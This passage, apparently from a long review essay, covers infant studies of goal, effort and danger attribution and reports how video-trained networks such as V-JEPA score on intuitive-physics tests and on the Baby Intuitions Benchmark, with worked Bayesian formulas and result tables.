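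$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{lift}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88,$$

and has it before her hand is anywhere near a cup. Somebody who had seen her pour tea into the blue cup, and so started at 0.8, would end at 0.97.

Removing the box gives a simple version of the barrier experiment. A level reach then takes 2 units of effort for either cup and a lifted one still takes 4, so the probability of a lift is 0.12 whichever cup she wants. The lift no longer carries any information about her goal, and it is surprising under both goals, with a surprisal of about 3.1 bits against 0.2 for a level reach.

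Woo and colleagues point out that the actor's first reaches in Woodward's experiment fit three goals equally well: getting the bear, getting to the place on the left, or making that particular movement. The reaches take the same effort under all three, so seeing them doesn't change how probable each goal is. Infants who expect the actor to follow the bear must already consider objects more likely goals of reaching than places or movements.

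The same reasoning can yield how much an agent wants something. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, write the utility of an action $A$ that leads to a state $S$ as reward minus cost:

$$U(A,S) = R(S) - C(A).$$

In 2017, Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke published experiments with ten-month-olds. To reach one target, an animated agent took a low-effort action but refused a medium-effort one. To reach the other, it took the medium-effort action but refused a high-effort one. If the three actions require 1, 3 and 5 units of effort, an agent that acts only when the reward exceeds the effort must value the first target at between 1 and 3, and the second at between 3 and 5. When the two targets then stood at equal distances with nothing in the way, the infants looked longer if the agent chose the first target. The result held whether the effort depended on the height of a barrier,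 the steepness of a ramp or the width of a gap, so no single visual feature explains it.

### Danger in other agents' actions

Effort is visible in a movement, because a higher jump follows a longer path. Liu, Pepe and colleagues wanted a deterrent that infants could not see in the movement, so they chose danger. Their agent jumped over trenches that differed only in depth. The jumps were physically identical and all succeeded.

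In the first experiment, 32 thirteen-month-olds saw the agent cross a shallow trench but refuse a medium one for one target, and cross a medium trench but refuse a deep one for the other. With the trenches gone, they looked for an average of 24.6 seconds when the agent chose the target it had risked less for and 21.5 seconds when it chose the other, a modest difference (p = 0.039). In the second experiment, 30 infants of the same age looked longer when the agent jumped a deep trench even though it could have jumped a shallow one.

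These infants had first watched a ball shatter at the bottom of the deeper trenches, so they might only have linked depth with an unpleasant crash. A third experiment therefore used a soft ball that squashed on landing and sprang back. Its 42 infants, aged 12 to 15 months, still looked longer at the deep jump (22.4 seconds, compared with 17.6). When there was no agent and a twinkling star drew their attention to each trench, they showed no preference for the deep one.

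There are two ways to put danger into the formula. One subtracts a further penalty, $D(A)$, as if danger were a property of the jump like its effort. The other adds up the possible outcomes:

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,R(S_i) - C(A).$$

Suppose a jump succeeds nine times in ten and success is worth 10, while a fall is worth −5 in a shallow trench and −50 in a deep one. Before subtracting effort, the expected value is 8.5 for the shallow jump and 4 for the deep one. An infant who reasons in this second way has to represent a fall that never happens in the clips. As Liu, Pepe and colleagues say, the experiments don't distinguish this way of reasoning from the first.

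Ten-month-olds' results were less clear. They failed the first task, passed the second in the laboratory, and failed the third, which they did at home over video calls. The age groups did not differ significantly on the first task alone. The age effect appeared only when the experimenters pooled the two tasks about avoiding danger.

### What longer looking shows

Psychologists still disagree about why infants look longer at these events. Any two events that differ in meaning also differ in appearance, and critics suspect that appearance sometimes explains the longer looking. To investigate, Liu, Lydic and colleagues scanned the brains of 49 adults watching events designed for infant studies. Early visual regions responded no differently to expected and unexpected events. Regions involved in goal-directed attention responded more to the unexpected ones, whether an object had passed through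 a wall or an agent had taken a pointless detour. A region involved in physical prediction also responded more to the physical violations. So the adults' surprise was not purely visual, but the study found a specialised response only to violations involving objects, not agents. Infants' brains may work differently from those of the adults scanned.

Even if infants do represent goals, they may not be attributing mental states. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. The first cites the outcome ("to get to the other side"), while the second cites the chicken's state of mind ("it wanted to be on the other side"). The paper argues that one-year-olds begin with the first kind of explanation, which needs only an action, an outcome and the physical constraints, and later extend it to the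 second. Every experiment described so far is consistent with infants using only the first kind. The arithmetic in the worked example, for instance, uses facts about cups and boxes, not the woman's beliefs.

Researchers can also measure what infants expect by recording where they look before an action ends, instead of how long they look afterwards. The results are mixed. In 2012 Cannon and Woodward reported that infants looked ahead to the agent's goal. In 2019 Ganglmayer and colleagues published a multi-laboratory replication in which infants expected the agent to repeat its old path instead, and in 2024 Gönül and colleagues reported the same of preschool children. Preschoolers can tell you what somebody wants, so these eye movements probably miss part of what they know. Because infants have also anticipated a reach to the old location on this measure, there is reason for caution in faulting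 an AI model for the same prediction.

### Disputed findings on beliefs and helpers

The evidence that infants understand beliefs is much weaker. Children pass spoken false-belief tests from about three and a half, when they already know a lot of language. A series of experiments from 2005 onwards, reviewed in *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023), seemed to show this ability much earlier. In an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, an actor had a false belief about which box held a toy, and 15-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the box that really held it. In another, by Buttelmann and colleagues, 18-month-olds saw an actor put a toy in one box and another person move it to a second. The actor then struggled to open the first box, which was now empty. The toddlers helped to open it if the actor had watched the move, but led the actor to the toy if the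 actor had been away. *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) defends the case for such early abilities.

Other laboratories then tried to repeat the findings, and many could not. The failures were most troubling for tests of anticipatory looking, some of which did not work even with adults. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiments together, decided to start with something simpler than false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report the outcome in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. A viewer who tracks what the chaser knows should look towards the correct exit when the chaser knows the hiding place, and show little or no preference when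 the chaser doesn't.

The 703 adults did this, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. The toddlers could follow the game and its goal, since they anticipated where the chaser would go on the simple familiarization trials. But Zimmer, a member of the collaboration, notes in a doctoral thesis that they looked towards the real hiding place in both conditions, and substantially more when the chaser was ignorant. If they had merely overlooked the chaser's knowledge, they should have looked there equally in both. Zimmer therefore suspects that the result was due to the animations, which differed in timing and may have been too demanding, since other studies find that toddlers of this age notice what people know.

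Positive results still appear. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) found that toddlers judged would-be helpers by their intentions, even when the helpers failed because of a false belief about a toy's location. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs, which fits the evidence better than a full theory of mind at 15 months does. Infant studies do not yet clearly prove that a learner can come to understand false beliefs without language. According to the argument about prediction, video should fall furthest behind text on beliefs, and the infant evidence does little to contradict this.

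A second famous finding has replicated less well. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill while a second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Most infants then preferred the helper. ManyBabies repeated the experiment in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, testing 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories. Some saw the climber, and others saw a control version with an inanimate object in its place. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would give.

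The hill experiment depends on infants' own preferences, though, and an infant could understand what the climber wanted without caring who helped. The result may also depend on how preference is measured. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference, using a different scenario with a ball and recording where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The paper suggests that reaching is a noisier measure because each infant makes only one choice. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* does not rely on infants' own preferences. In one of its experiments, a helper chose B over A and C over B, and looking times then measured whether infants expected the helper to choose A or C. This extends the 2017 work on effort and value from wanting things to caring about others.

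### Innate systems, own actions and watching

Core knowledge is often taken to mean innate knowledge, which some evidence supports but does not establish. Torabian and Grossman report that within days of birth infants prefer to look at faces, at the movement of living bodies, and at shapes that start moving on their own. By three months, infants who have repeatedly watched a self-propelled box move toward a cone show more interest when it moves toward something new. But a preference for faces doesn't show that newborns understand goals, and three-month-olds could have learned about goals during the hundreds of waking hours they have already spent among people.

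On a rival account, infants learn about others' goals by pursuing their own. *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events* (Elsner and Adam, 2021) reviews the role of this experience and of cues in the agent's appearance and movement. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with "sticky mittens". Three-month-olds can't yet grasp things, and in Woodward's test they look equally long at both reaches. Experimenters gave some of them Velcro-covered mittens that stuck to toys when the infants swiped at them. After this practice, the infants expected the actor to reach for the same toy as before.

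Woo and colleagues raise two difficulties. The first is conceptual. If infants get only light, sound and the feel of movement from their own actions, how do they discover that they themselves have goals? A video model faces the same problem with less information to solve it with. The second is that infants understand many actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier. Infants may have learned something simpler from the mittens, that touching a toy makes it move. Consistent with this, the trained infants passed the test only when the actor also wore a mitten.

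In a 2019 study by Liu and colleagues, three-month-olds with no prior practice watched a person reach over a barrier to touch a ball, which lit up and made a sound on contact. When the barrier was gone, the infants expected the person to reach directly for the ball. They had no such expectation if the hand had stopped short of the ball and the ball had lit up by itself.

To find out why three-month-olds fail Woodward's test, Woo and colleagues repeated it with toys that changed colour on contact. The 20 infants still looked equally long at both reaches, for 22.00 and 22.02 seconds. Perhaps they saw that the reach had a goal but had no reason to think the goal was the bear rather than the place on the left. To test this, the experimenters showed some infants an actor reaching for the same toy in two different places, and others an actor reaching to the same place for different toys. Both groups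 learned the actor's goal and looked longer when the actor abandoned it. Infants did not infer a goal this way when the actor's movements were passive. In terms of the worked example, three-month-olds can already update on what they see an actor do, but they start with a flat prior over the possible goals. Woo and colleagues suggest that watching many kinds of action might later teach them that people usually reach for objects and walk to places.

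This is good evidence that infants can attribute goals without language or practice at the action in question. It also comes close to learning from video, since the infants watched recorded clips and needed only about a dozen. But the clips only had to show them *which* goal the actor had, because the infants already understood that a reach has a goal. In their first three months, people had fed them, picked them up and come when they cried, and they had turned their heads to see things and kicked to move them. Evolution may also have prepared them to look at the right things from the start. Infants' own experience may matter more for harder inferences. Liu, Pepe and colleagues note that infants begin to reason reliably about danger at around the age when they begin to walk, and might learn about it from their own falls or from the alarm of nearby adults.

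If infants learn what reaching is for mainly by watching, a video model might learn it the same way. Studies of infants can't settle whether watching is enough, because infants also do other things. A video encoder such as V-JEPA 2's learns from footage alone, and it was trained on a million hours, far more than any infant has watched. Researchers have since turned several of these infant experiments into a test for AI models, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

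## What video-trained networks expect of objects and of agents

Violation-of-expectation tests can cover both objects and agents, so they can show whether models trained on video learn more about objects than about agents, as the argument from training pressure predicts. Researchers have often tested large video models on objects, but hardly ever on agents.

### V-JEPA and the vanishing ball

The best-known test of objects comes from Garrido and colleagues, who showed V-JEPA three collections of paired videos. One video in each pair breaks a physical rule. A ball might roll behind a screen, for example, and be gone when the screen comes down. IntPhys and GRASP contain simulated scenes, and InfLevel contains filmed ones. At each time $t$, the model takes in $C$ frames of the video $V$ and predicts the representation of the next $M$. Its "surprise" is

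$$S_t = \big\| p_\phi(f_\theta(V_{t:t+C})) - g_\psi(V_{t:t+C+M}) \big\|_1,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the encoder, $p_\phi$ the predictor and $g_\psi$ the second encoder, which supplies the correct representation of the later frames. The experimenters averaged $S_t$ over each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. On a much larger private set of IntPhys videos, the biggest V-JEPA model made errors on fewer than 0.3% of pairs for each property, while people recruited online made errors on 12.5% to 30%. Much of that lead came from comparing the two videos in each pair. When the model had to classify single videos as possible or impossible, its error rate rose to between 19% and 30%, compared with 24% to 38% for people.

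On the same test, VideoMAE V2, whose error was measured in pixels, did barely better than networks with random weights. The video-language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored near chance. Both have long been superseded, and their task was different because the experimenters asked them in words which video was impossible. Gemini did not choose a video in 10 to 15% of cases, which the experimenters counted as errors.

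V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2 both learned from video without text, yet V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and VideoMAE V2 scored close to chance. Modality can't explain that difference. The prediction target might, because V-JEPA predicts representations and VideoMAE V2 predicts pixels, but the two models also learned from different footage.

All these scores are best cases, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the highest score for each model and each physical property. V-JEPA scored somewhat lower with a single setting throughout, but still above chance.

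V-JEPA also failed on several properties. Garrido and colleagues trained five smaller versions and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The trained versions averaged 86% on object permanence in IntPhys, against 51% for the untrained networks. On GRASP's test of whether objects need support, they averaged 98%, against 58%. But they did not reliably outperform the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel.

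The InfLevel failures occur because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Those videos begin by showing whether a container has a bottom, and the model no longer has that information when the object drops. The failures on collisions are harder to explain. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos or too fast for the frame rate, or that a learner may need to push things around itself. This weakness could also affect what a network expects of agents. If it doesn't expect a struck ball to move, it may not expect a cup to move when a hand takes hold of it, and most goals people have for objects involve moving them.

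### What the result depends on

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA in several ways to find out where its expectations came from. The choice of footage made a large difference. A model trained only on Something-Something V2, which contains short clips of people throwing or uncovering things, scored close to chance on IntPhys. A model trained on Kinetics scored better, and one trained on HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials, scored best.

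Quantity doesn't explain the tutorials' better results. HowTo100M contains about 15 years of video, but a model trained repeatedly on the same 128 hours of it still scored above 70% on every property. Something-Something V2 has about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, which probably add up to more than 128 hours. So content alone can determine whether a video model passes, even when the modality and training objective stay the same.

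Model size mattered less, and a model with 115 million weights still scored over 85%. How parts of the video were hidden also made little difference. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by about 5 points, compared with about 20 points on ordinary video classification.

V-JEPA's usual training never requires it to predict the end of a clip from the beginning. When its trainers also hid the last quarter of each clip, so that it had to make this prediction, it scored slightly worse. A network can apparently learn what objects will do next just by filling gaps. This may not work for people's choices, because objects are solid in every frame, while a woman's choice between two cups is open only for a moment.

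Garrido and colleagues conclude that learning intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge, by which they mean knowledge of objects. Their result has no bearing on the other half of the core knowledge hypothesis, that understanding agents requires a separate system.

### Training on what infants see

If 128 hours of tutorials are enough, video from an infant's point of view might work even better. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week. They tested it on IntPhys2, a harder successor to IntPhys with changing shadows, natural occlusion and, in some scenes, a moving camera.

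The model scored 50% on IntPhys2, which is chance. But V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored only 52%, and a VideoMAE model trained on SAYCam scored 53%. The V-JEPA model that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored highest, at 54%. The same model scored above 70% on every property of the original IntPhys. People score 96% on IntPhys2.

Su and colleagues infer that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need records of the child's movements. That is more than the scores support, because a test on which every model is within four points of chance is too hard to show whether one kind of footage teaches more than another. The low scores do suggest that V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys depended partly on that test's clean, simple scenes.

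Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had more success with children's video. Their network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches of another, taken up to 450 milliseconds later, and must predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second mainly show what has moved. After training, the experimenters can test the network by altering a patch. If they shift one patch of a cup, the network predicts that the rest of the cup will move with it and the table will stay where it was, which reveals where the cup ends.

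Aw and colleagues trained one version of the new network on 868 hours of BabyView, another collection of head-camera video. They tested it on short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pulling away the lower of two stacked blocks. This version was right nearly every time in most categories. The standard V-JEPA 2 was too, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView was not. A version of the new network trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well as the one trained on 868 hours.

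This network predicts pixels, so predicting pixels does not prevent a model from learning how objects behave. On the same footage, it even beat a model that predicts representations, although on IntPhys predicting representations worked better than predicting pixels. But the test used here is lenient, because the network receives the hand's final position and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than the first frame is. Almost any movement in the right direction would pass. The scenes are also too short to test whether the network expects a hidden object to still exist, and Aw and colleagues warn that V-JEPA's low scores may reflect the lack of a good way to query it.

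Parts of the network consistently tracked the hand, which Aw and colleagues call the "causal agent", when predicting where an object would go. This doesn't show that the network attributes goals to the hand, because tracking a stick, which has no goals, would be just as useful if the stick pushed the object.

### Disputes over what prediction error measures

In November 2026, two groups questioned whether V-JEPA's error measures physical surprise at all. Hristov and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's error rose whenever a falling ball stopped, whether it was over a platform or a gap. They also tried to use the error to detect impossible events. They chose the cut-off that best separated possible from impossible events in 24 practice scenes, then applied it to 256 new ones.

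The detector was right 53.9% of the time overall. It did well over the gap (80.7%) but far worse than chance over the platform (27.1%), where it flagged every normal landing as impossible. Oddly, in other tests, repeating one frame for a whole clip usually produced a higher error than the original moving video, and changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

Paired tests like IntPhys avoid some of these problems because both videos have the same colours and background. But the videos can still differ in movement, since a violation usually changes how something moves. In one example from Xu and Cai, three V-JEPA models had a larger error for the possible video in exactly the region where the violation occurred in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect that an object moved there only in the possible video.

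Measuring error only at the place and time of the violation helps show whether a model's score reflects the violation itself. The V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam scored about 80% on whether objects follow continuous paths by the usual whole-clip measure, but only 54% by the local one, so most of its apparent success came from error elsewhere in the picture. A larger V-JEPA trained on varied internet video rose from about 68% to 73%, which indicates that its error did occur at the violation. All four models that Xu and Cai tested scored below 50% by either measure on whether moving objects keep their direction.

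Probes give yet another ranking. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained several kinds of probe to tell possible from impossible events. The most powerful probes could relate different moments of a clip to each other. On closely matched pairs of more natural videos, they classified both videos correctly in 95% of pairs using V-JEPA's activations, 92% using VideoMAE's and 83% using those of LTX-Video, a video generator.

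On IntPhys2, the same kind of probe did best with VideoMAE, ranking both possible clips above both impossible ones in 74% of scenes, compared with 66% for V-JEPA 2. Random scores would produce this ranking in one scene in six. With a simple linear probe, the original VideoMAE fell to 31%.

Even though a powerful probe can learn from its labels, these results make it likely that networks trained to predict pixels can contain information about physical events that their prediction error does not reveal. VideoMAE V2's failure in the 2025 comparison therefore may not mean that it lacked such information. The same could be true of goals, so an encoder whose prediction error did not rise when a hand reached for the wrong cup might still contain information about which cup was the right one.

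Training can also make a model's error better at separating impossible events from changes in appearance. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) describes a world model that learns by comparing what different actions would lead to from the same starting point. In one simulated task, its peak error when an object jumped to a new place, which no action could have caused, was 7.5 times its error for a change of colour. For the earlier LeWorldModel, the ratio was 1.3. The difference between the models' ratios was smaller on two other tasks (3.4 against 2.5, and 3.0 against 1.9). Both models receive the actions during training, which ordinary video does not include.

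### The Flip Test

Video generators can be tested differently, because their videos show what they predict. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of nearly identical starting pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box at a table's edge might be a few millimetres short of its tipping point in one picture and a few millimetres past it in the other. The generator continues both pictures, and two Gemini models judge whether the box falls in each video. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and always showing the same outcome would get none.

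The best of 11 generators, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved an average of 18.3% of the pairs. It solved 31.3% of the pairs with realistic scenes, but no generator solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs, which gave fewer visual hints. Generators failed mainly because they tended to show the same outcome in both videos of a pair. Where the judges could tell what happened, this occurred in 72% of the realistic pairs and 89% of the simulated ones.

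When a generator did change its predicted outcome, it was seldom because the box had crossed the tipping point. Luo and colleagues also moved the box the same distance without crossing that point, and the generators changed their predictions about as often as when it did cross. A video-language model given the same pictures changed its answer on 61% of the moves that crossed the point and 15% of those that didn't. Another, Gemini 4 Argon, solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs by answering in words from the picture alone, and 93.3% when it could write programs to measure the picture.

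The generators fail partly because they have trouble drawing the outcome. But Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7% when the prompt stated what would happen, so it could often draw an outcome that it couldn't predict.

In the 2025 experiments, the video-language models were near chance and a video encoder did far better. In the Flip Test, video-language models did far better than the generators. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on video rather than text, since generators also learn from captions and the Gemini models also learn from pictures and video. The two results still rule out the claim that training on video gives a model a good general grasp of objects. V-JEPA's strength is narrow, and showing that video models understand objects better than they understand agents would require testing the same model on both.

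### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests what networks expect of agents. It adapts classic infant experiments into short silent animations that a computer can produce by the thousand. A simple shape, the agent, moves around a grid seen from above. The viewer watches eight clips that establish how the agent behaves, then an ending that is either expected or unexpected. As in the infant experiments, the unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier clips.

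Three of the six tasks concern goals. The *goal-directed* task repeats Woodward's experiment using shapes. After the two objects change places, the agent goes either to its usual object or to its usual location. The *multi-agent* task tests whether a preference belongs to an individual. If one agent has always chosen the blue object, it should be odd for that agent to choose the red one, but not for a new agent to do so. In the *inaccessible-goal* task, barriers sometimes enclose the preferred object, which makes it reasonable for the agent to go to the other one.

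Two tasks concern efficiency. In the *efficient-agent* task, an agent that had to go around a barrier keeps taking the detour after the barrier has gone. The *inefficient-agent* task begins with an agent that takes detours for no reason, and tests what viewers expect of it later. In the last task, on *instrumental action*, the agent first needs a key to remove a barrier around its goal. Later the barrier no longer blocks the way, so the agent has no reason to fetch the key again.

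For *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed these animations to 11-month-olds over video calls. The 26 infants in the first experiment looked longer at the unexpected ending in the goal-directed task (p = 0.040) and the efficient-agent task (p = 0.016). The second experiment covered all six tasks, with 58 infants and 288 sessions. Both effects appeared again (p = 0.049 and p = 0.008), but the other four tasks produced no clear effect.

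The infants' failures may reflect the design of the animations more than the infants' abilities. In the multi-agent task, infants looked slightly longer at the expected ending, perhaps just because a new agent appeared only in that ending. In the task with the key, they had never handled such a key and may not have understood what it did. In earlier studies where infants did understand tools, the tools were familiar or the infants could try them first.

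Stojnić and colleagues also say that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently. The evidence for this is thin. The infants showed no significant surprise when such an agent took another detour (p = 0.119). The claim rests partly on the lack of a significant difference from the efficient-agent task, which noisy data could easily produce. The effects in the goal-directed task are only just significant, but there are two of them and they agree with 25 years of work on reaching.

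### The first networks to take the test

Gandhi and colleagues tested small neural networks trained on about 22,000 episodes, each in the same format of eight clips and an ending. Two networks learned to imitate the agent by predicting its next move. A third, the video network, predicted the pixels of the next frame. Each network condensed the eight opening clips into a list of numbers describing the agent, then used it to predict what the agent would do in the ending. A network's surprise was its largest prediction error on any single frame. In the table, 50% is chance, and the infant column refers to the second experiment.

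| Task | Did infants look longer at the unexpected ending? | Imitation network without memory for order | Imitation network with memory for order | Video network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Yes | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| Multi-agent | No clear effect | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Inaccessible goal | No clear effect | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% |
| Efficient agent | Yes | 94.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% |
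| Inefficient agent | No clear effect | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| Instrumental action | No clear effect | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% |

In the networks' version of the inefficient-agent task, which differs from the infants', a network passes if it gives a detour a lower surprise score when the agent has always taken detours.

The first row shows the swapped-cups test discussed earlier. One imitation network scored well below chance because it predicted that the agent would return to the old location. The other two ignored the agent's history and predicted in about 70% of trials that it would go to the closer object. All three were trained on about 8,000 episodes in which an agent consistently preferred one object, but the objects in those episodes were right beside the agent, and the networks couldn't generalize that preference to trials in which the agent had to travel.

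The networks did much better on efficiency. The video network's prediction error was almost always larger for the unnecessary detour, even though the detour was the familiar path. A network that only predicts pixels can evidently learn from video that agents take short routes, at least in a world of flat shapes. This fits the argument about training pressure quite well, because the shape of a route affects many frames, while a preference between two objects settles only one choice. But short routes are also easier to predict because the network doesn't have to remember the individual agent, and the video network expected them even from agents that had never taken one.

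Some of the other high scores are misleading. In the task with the key, the video network scored 99.7% when the barrier was gone but 62.9% when the test depended on whether the barrier was in the way. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the networks expected the agent to head straight for its goal.

Stojnić and colleagues compared the pattern of surprise across the six tasks in infants and in the networks. The typical difference from the infants was 0.297 for the video network and higher for the other two. A hypothetical viewer with no expectations differed by only 0.143, so the networks' wrong expectations made them less similar to the infants than having no expectations would have. However, the comparison favours the hypothetical viewer because infants had no clear reaction to four of the six tasks.

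A year after the benchmark came out, Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, tested a video transformer, a newer type of network. Its overall scores were closer to those of infants, but they found from its errors that it tended to exploit peculiarities of the training clips.

These older results come from small networks trained mostly or wholly on cartoons of shapes on a grid. Their training never showed a person reaching for anything. Their failure shows that about 22,000 episodes of such cartoons did not teach those networks about object goals, but it is weak evidence about an encoder trained on a million hours of video of people cooking and repairing things.

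### Solutions with built-in structure

A program that starts with the right assumptions can solve the benchmark almost perfectly. The model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on every task and subtask. It uses inverse planning, with an extra layer that carries information about each agent from one clip to the next. It estimates how strongly each agent prefers each object and how efficiently the agent moves.

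The preferences work like a tally. The model begins with a small count $\alpha_k$ for each object $k$ and adds one whenever the agent chooses it. If $n_k$ is the number of times the agent has chosen object $k$, the probability that it will choose blue next is

$$P(\text{blue}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{blue}} + n_{\text{blue}}}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + n_k)}.$$

Suppose there are two objects, one blue and one red, and both counts start at 1 (invented values). After an agent goes to the blue object eight times, the model gives blue a probability of 9/10. A new agent has no counts of its own yet, so the model still gives blue a probability of 1/2 for that agent, which solves the multi-agent task. If barriers enclose the blue object, the model removes it from the options and predicts that the agent will choose red.

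One measure of surprise is how much the probability the model assigns to a goal changes once the agent moves. If the agent heads for blue, the probability of blue rises by about 0.1, from 0.9 to nearly 1. If it heads for red, the probability of blue falls by about 0.9. The model combines this measure with two similar ones, one for the agent's efficiency and one for how well its movements fit the model as a whole.

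The tally counts objects rather than places, so swapping the objects doesn't change it. The goal-directed task is therefore easy for the Bayesian model, which was not given locations as possible goals. For the reported scores, the model also received the positions of the agent, objects and barriers directly, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. The result shows which knowledge is sufficient for the task. A video model would have to acquire that knowledge from footage and also learn to see the agents and objects.

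The same pattern appears in other studies. *AGENT* (2021) tests models with animations about goal preferences, efficient action, hidden obstacles and the trade-off between effort and reward. A model with built-in planning and physics generalised better than a neural network, but it needed an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that a model of this kind matched people's judgements of animated social scenes better than neural networks did.

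*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* suggests that building in a single distinction, between animate and inanimate things, can substantially help a network learn. Treger and Ullman made sequences of still pictures in which living actors, such as a girl or an animal, follow an object to its new place, while a suitcase or a book returns to the old location. They trained two copies of a network to predict the next move, and also gave one copy a label for whether the actor was animate.

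With 320 examples, the network with the label soon predicted every move correctly. The network without it reached about 80%, or 87% with four times as many examples. With actors neither network had seen before, the one with the label again predicted every move correctly, while the other was right 65% of the time, even though the earlier pictures in each sequence showed how the new actor behaved.

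The label made the task much easier, because in these pictures it determines the rule. It meant nothing to the network at first, so the network had to learn what followed from it. A video encoder that represents living things and objects differently would already have something like the label, and might need only a few examples to learn that agents pursue what they want.

### The missing test of current encoders

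No published study appears to have tested the prediction that an encoder trained without text will expect the woman to reach for the old place. V-JEPA 2 and its relatives have been tested on IntPhys, IntPhys2, GRASP and several other benchmarks about objects, but there seem to be no results for any current video encoder on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, on AGENT or on animations of chasing and fleeing shapes. This is the most important gap in the evidence on whether video teaches less about agents than text does.

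The disputes about physical surprise show how such a test should work. Suppose a hand has repeatedly reached left for a blue cup. The blue cup then swaps places with another cup in half the videos and stays put in the rest, and finally the hand reaches left or right. An encoder whose error depends only on the familiar path will have a higher error for reaching right in both cases. An encoder that has attributed to the hand the goal of getting the blue cup should have a higher error when the hand reaches for the other cup, which is on the right if the cups stayed put and on the left if they swapped.

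V-JEPA 2's error did not switch in the experiment with the ball and the platform, which had the same design. It might not switch with the cups either, for reasons unrelated to agents, so the experimenters would also need a probe for which cup the hand is about to take. Replacing the hand with a stick would test whether the encoder treats people differently from things, as Woodward's infants did. Filmed reaches would be a fairer test than flat shapes on a grid, which look nothing like the encoder's training videos.

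Limited memory could still confound the result. The V-JEPA models of 2025 processed three or four seconds of video at a time, which is less time than eight reaches take. An encoder that predicted the wrong reach might have lost the earlier ones, just as it lost the information about whether the container had a bottom.

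## Intentions and relationships in social scenes: video models against language models

The experiments that come closest to directly comparing video and language models use short clips of people doing things together. Participants rate or compare the clips, and researchers measure how well each model's activations predict those judgments. The video models receive the clips, but the language models receive captions that other people wrote after watching them, which makes the results hard to interpret.

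### Ratings of 250 clips

The largest of these comparisons, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), tested 348 image models, eight video models and over two dozen language models on 250 three-second clips of everyday actions. At least ten people rated each clip on eight scales. Three scales concern the layout of the scene, such as whether two people are facing each other. The other five cover whether people are acting on an object, acting together or communicating, and how pleasant and intense the scene is. For the language models, another 150 people wrote one-sentence captions, at least five for each clip.

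Like a probe, the test fits a linear regression on 200 clips to predict the ratings from a model's activations. The model's score is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings on the other 50 clips.

| Rating | Type of the single best model | Average of language models compared with video models |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | Image | No significant difference |
| Distance between people | Image | No significant difference |
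| Facing each other | Image | No significant difference |
| Acting on an object | Language | No significant difference |
| Communicating | Language | No significant difference |
| Acting together | Language | Language models better |
| Pleasantness | Language | No significant difference |
| Intensity | Language | Language models better |

A language model came first on all five ratings of action and feeling, but language models as a group beat the video models on only two. They beat the image models on those two and on pleasantness.

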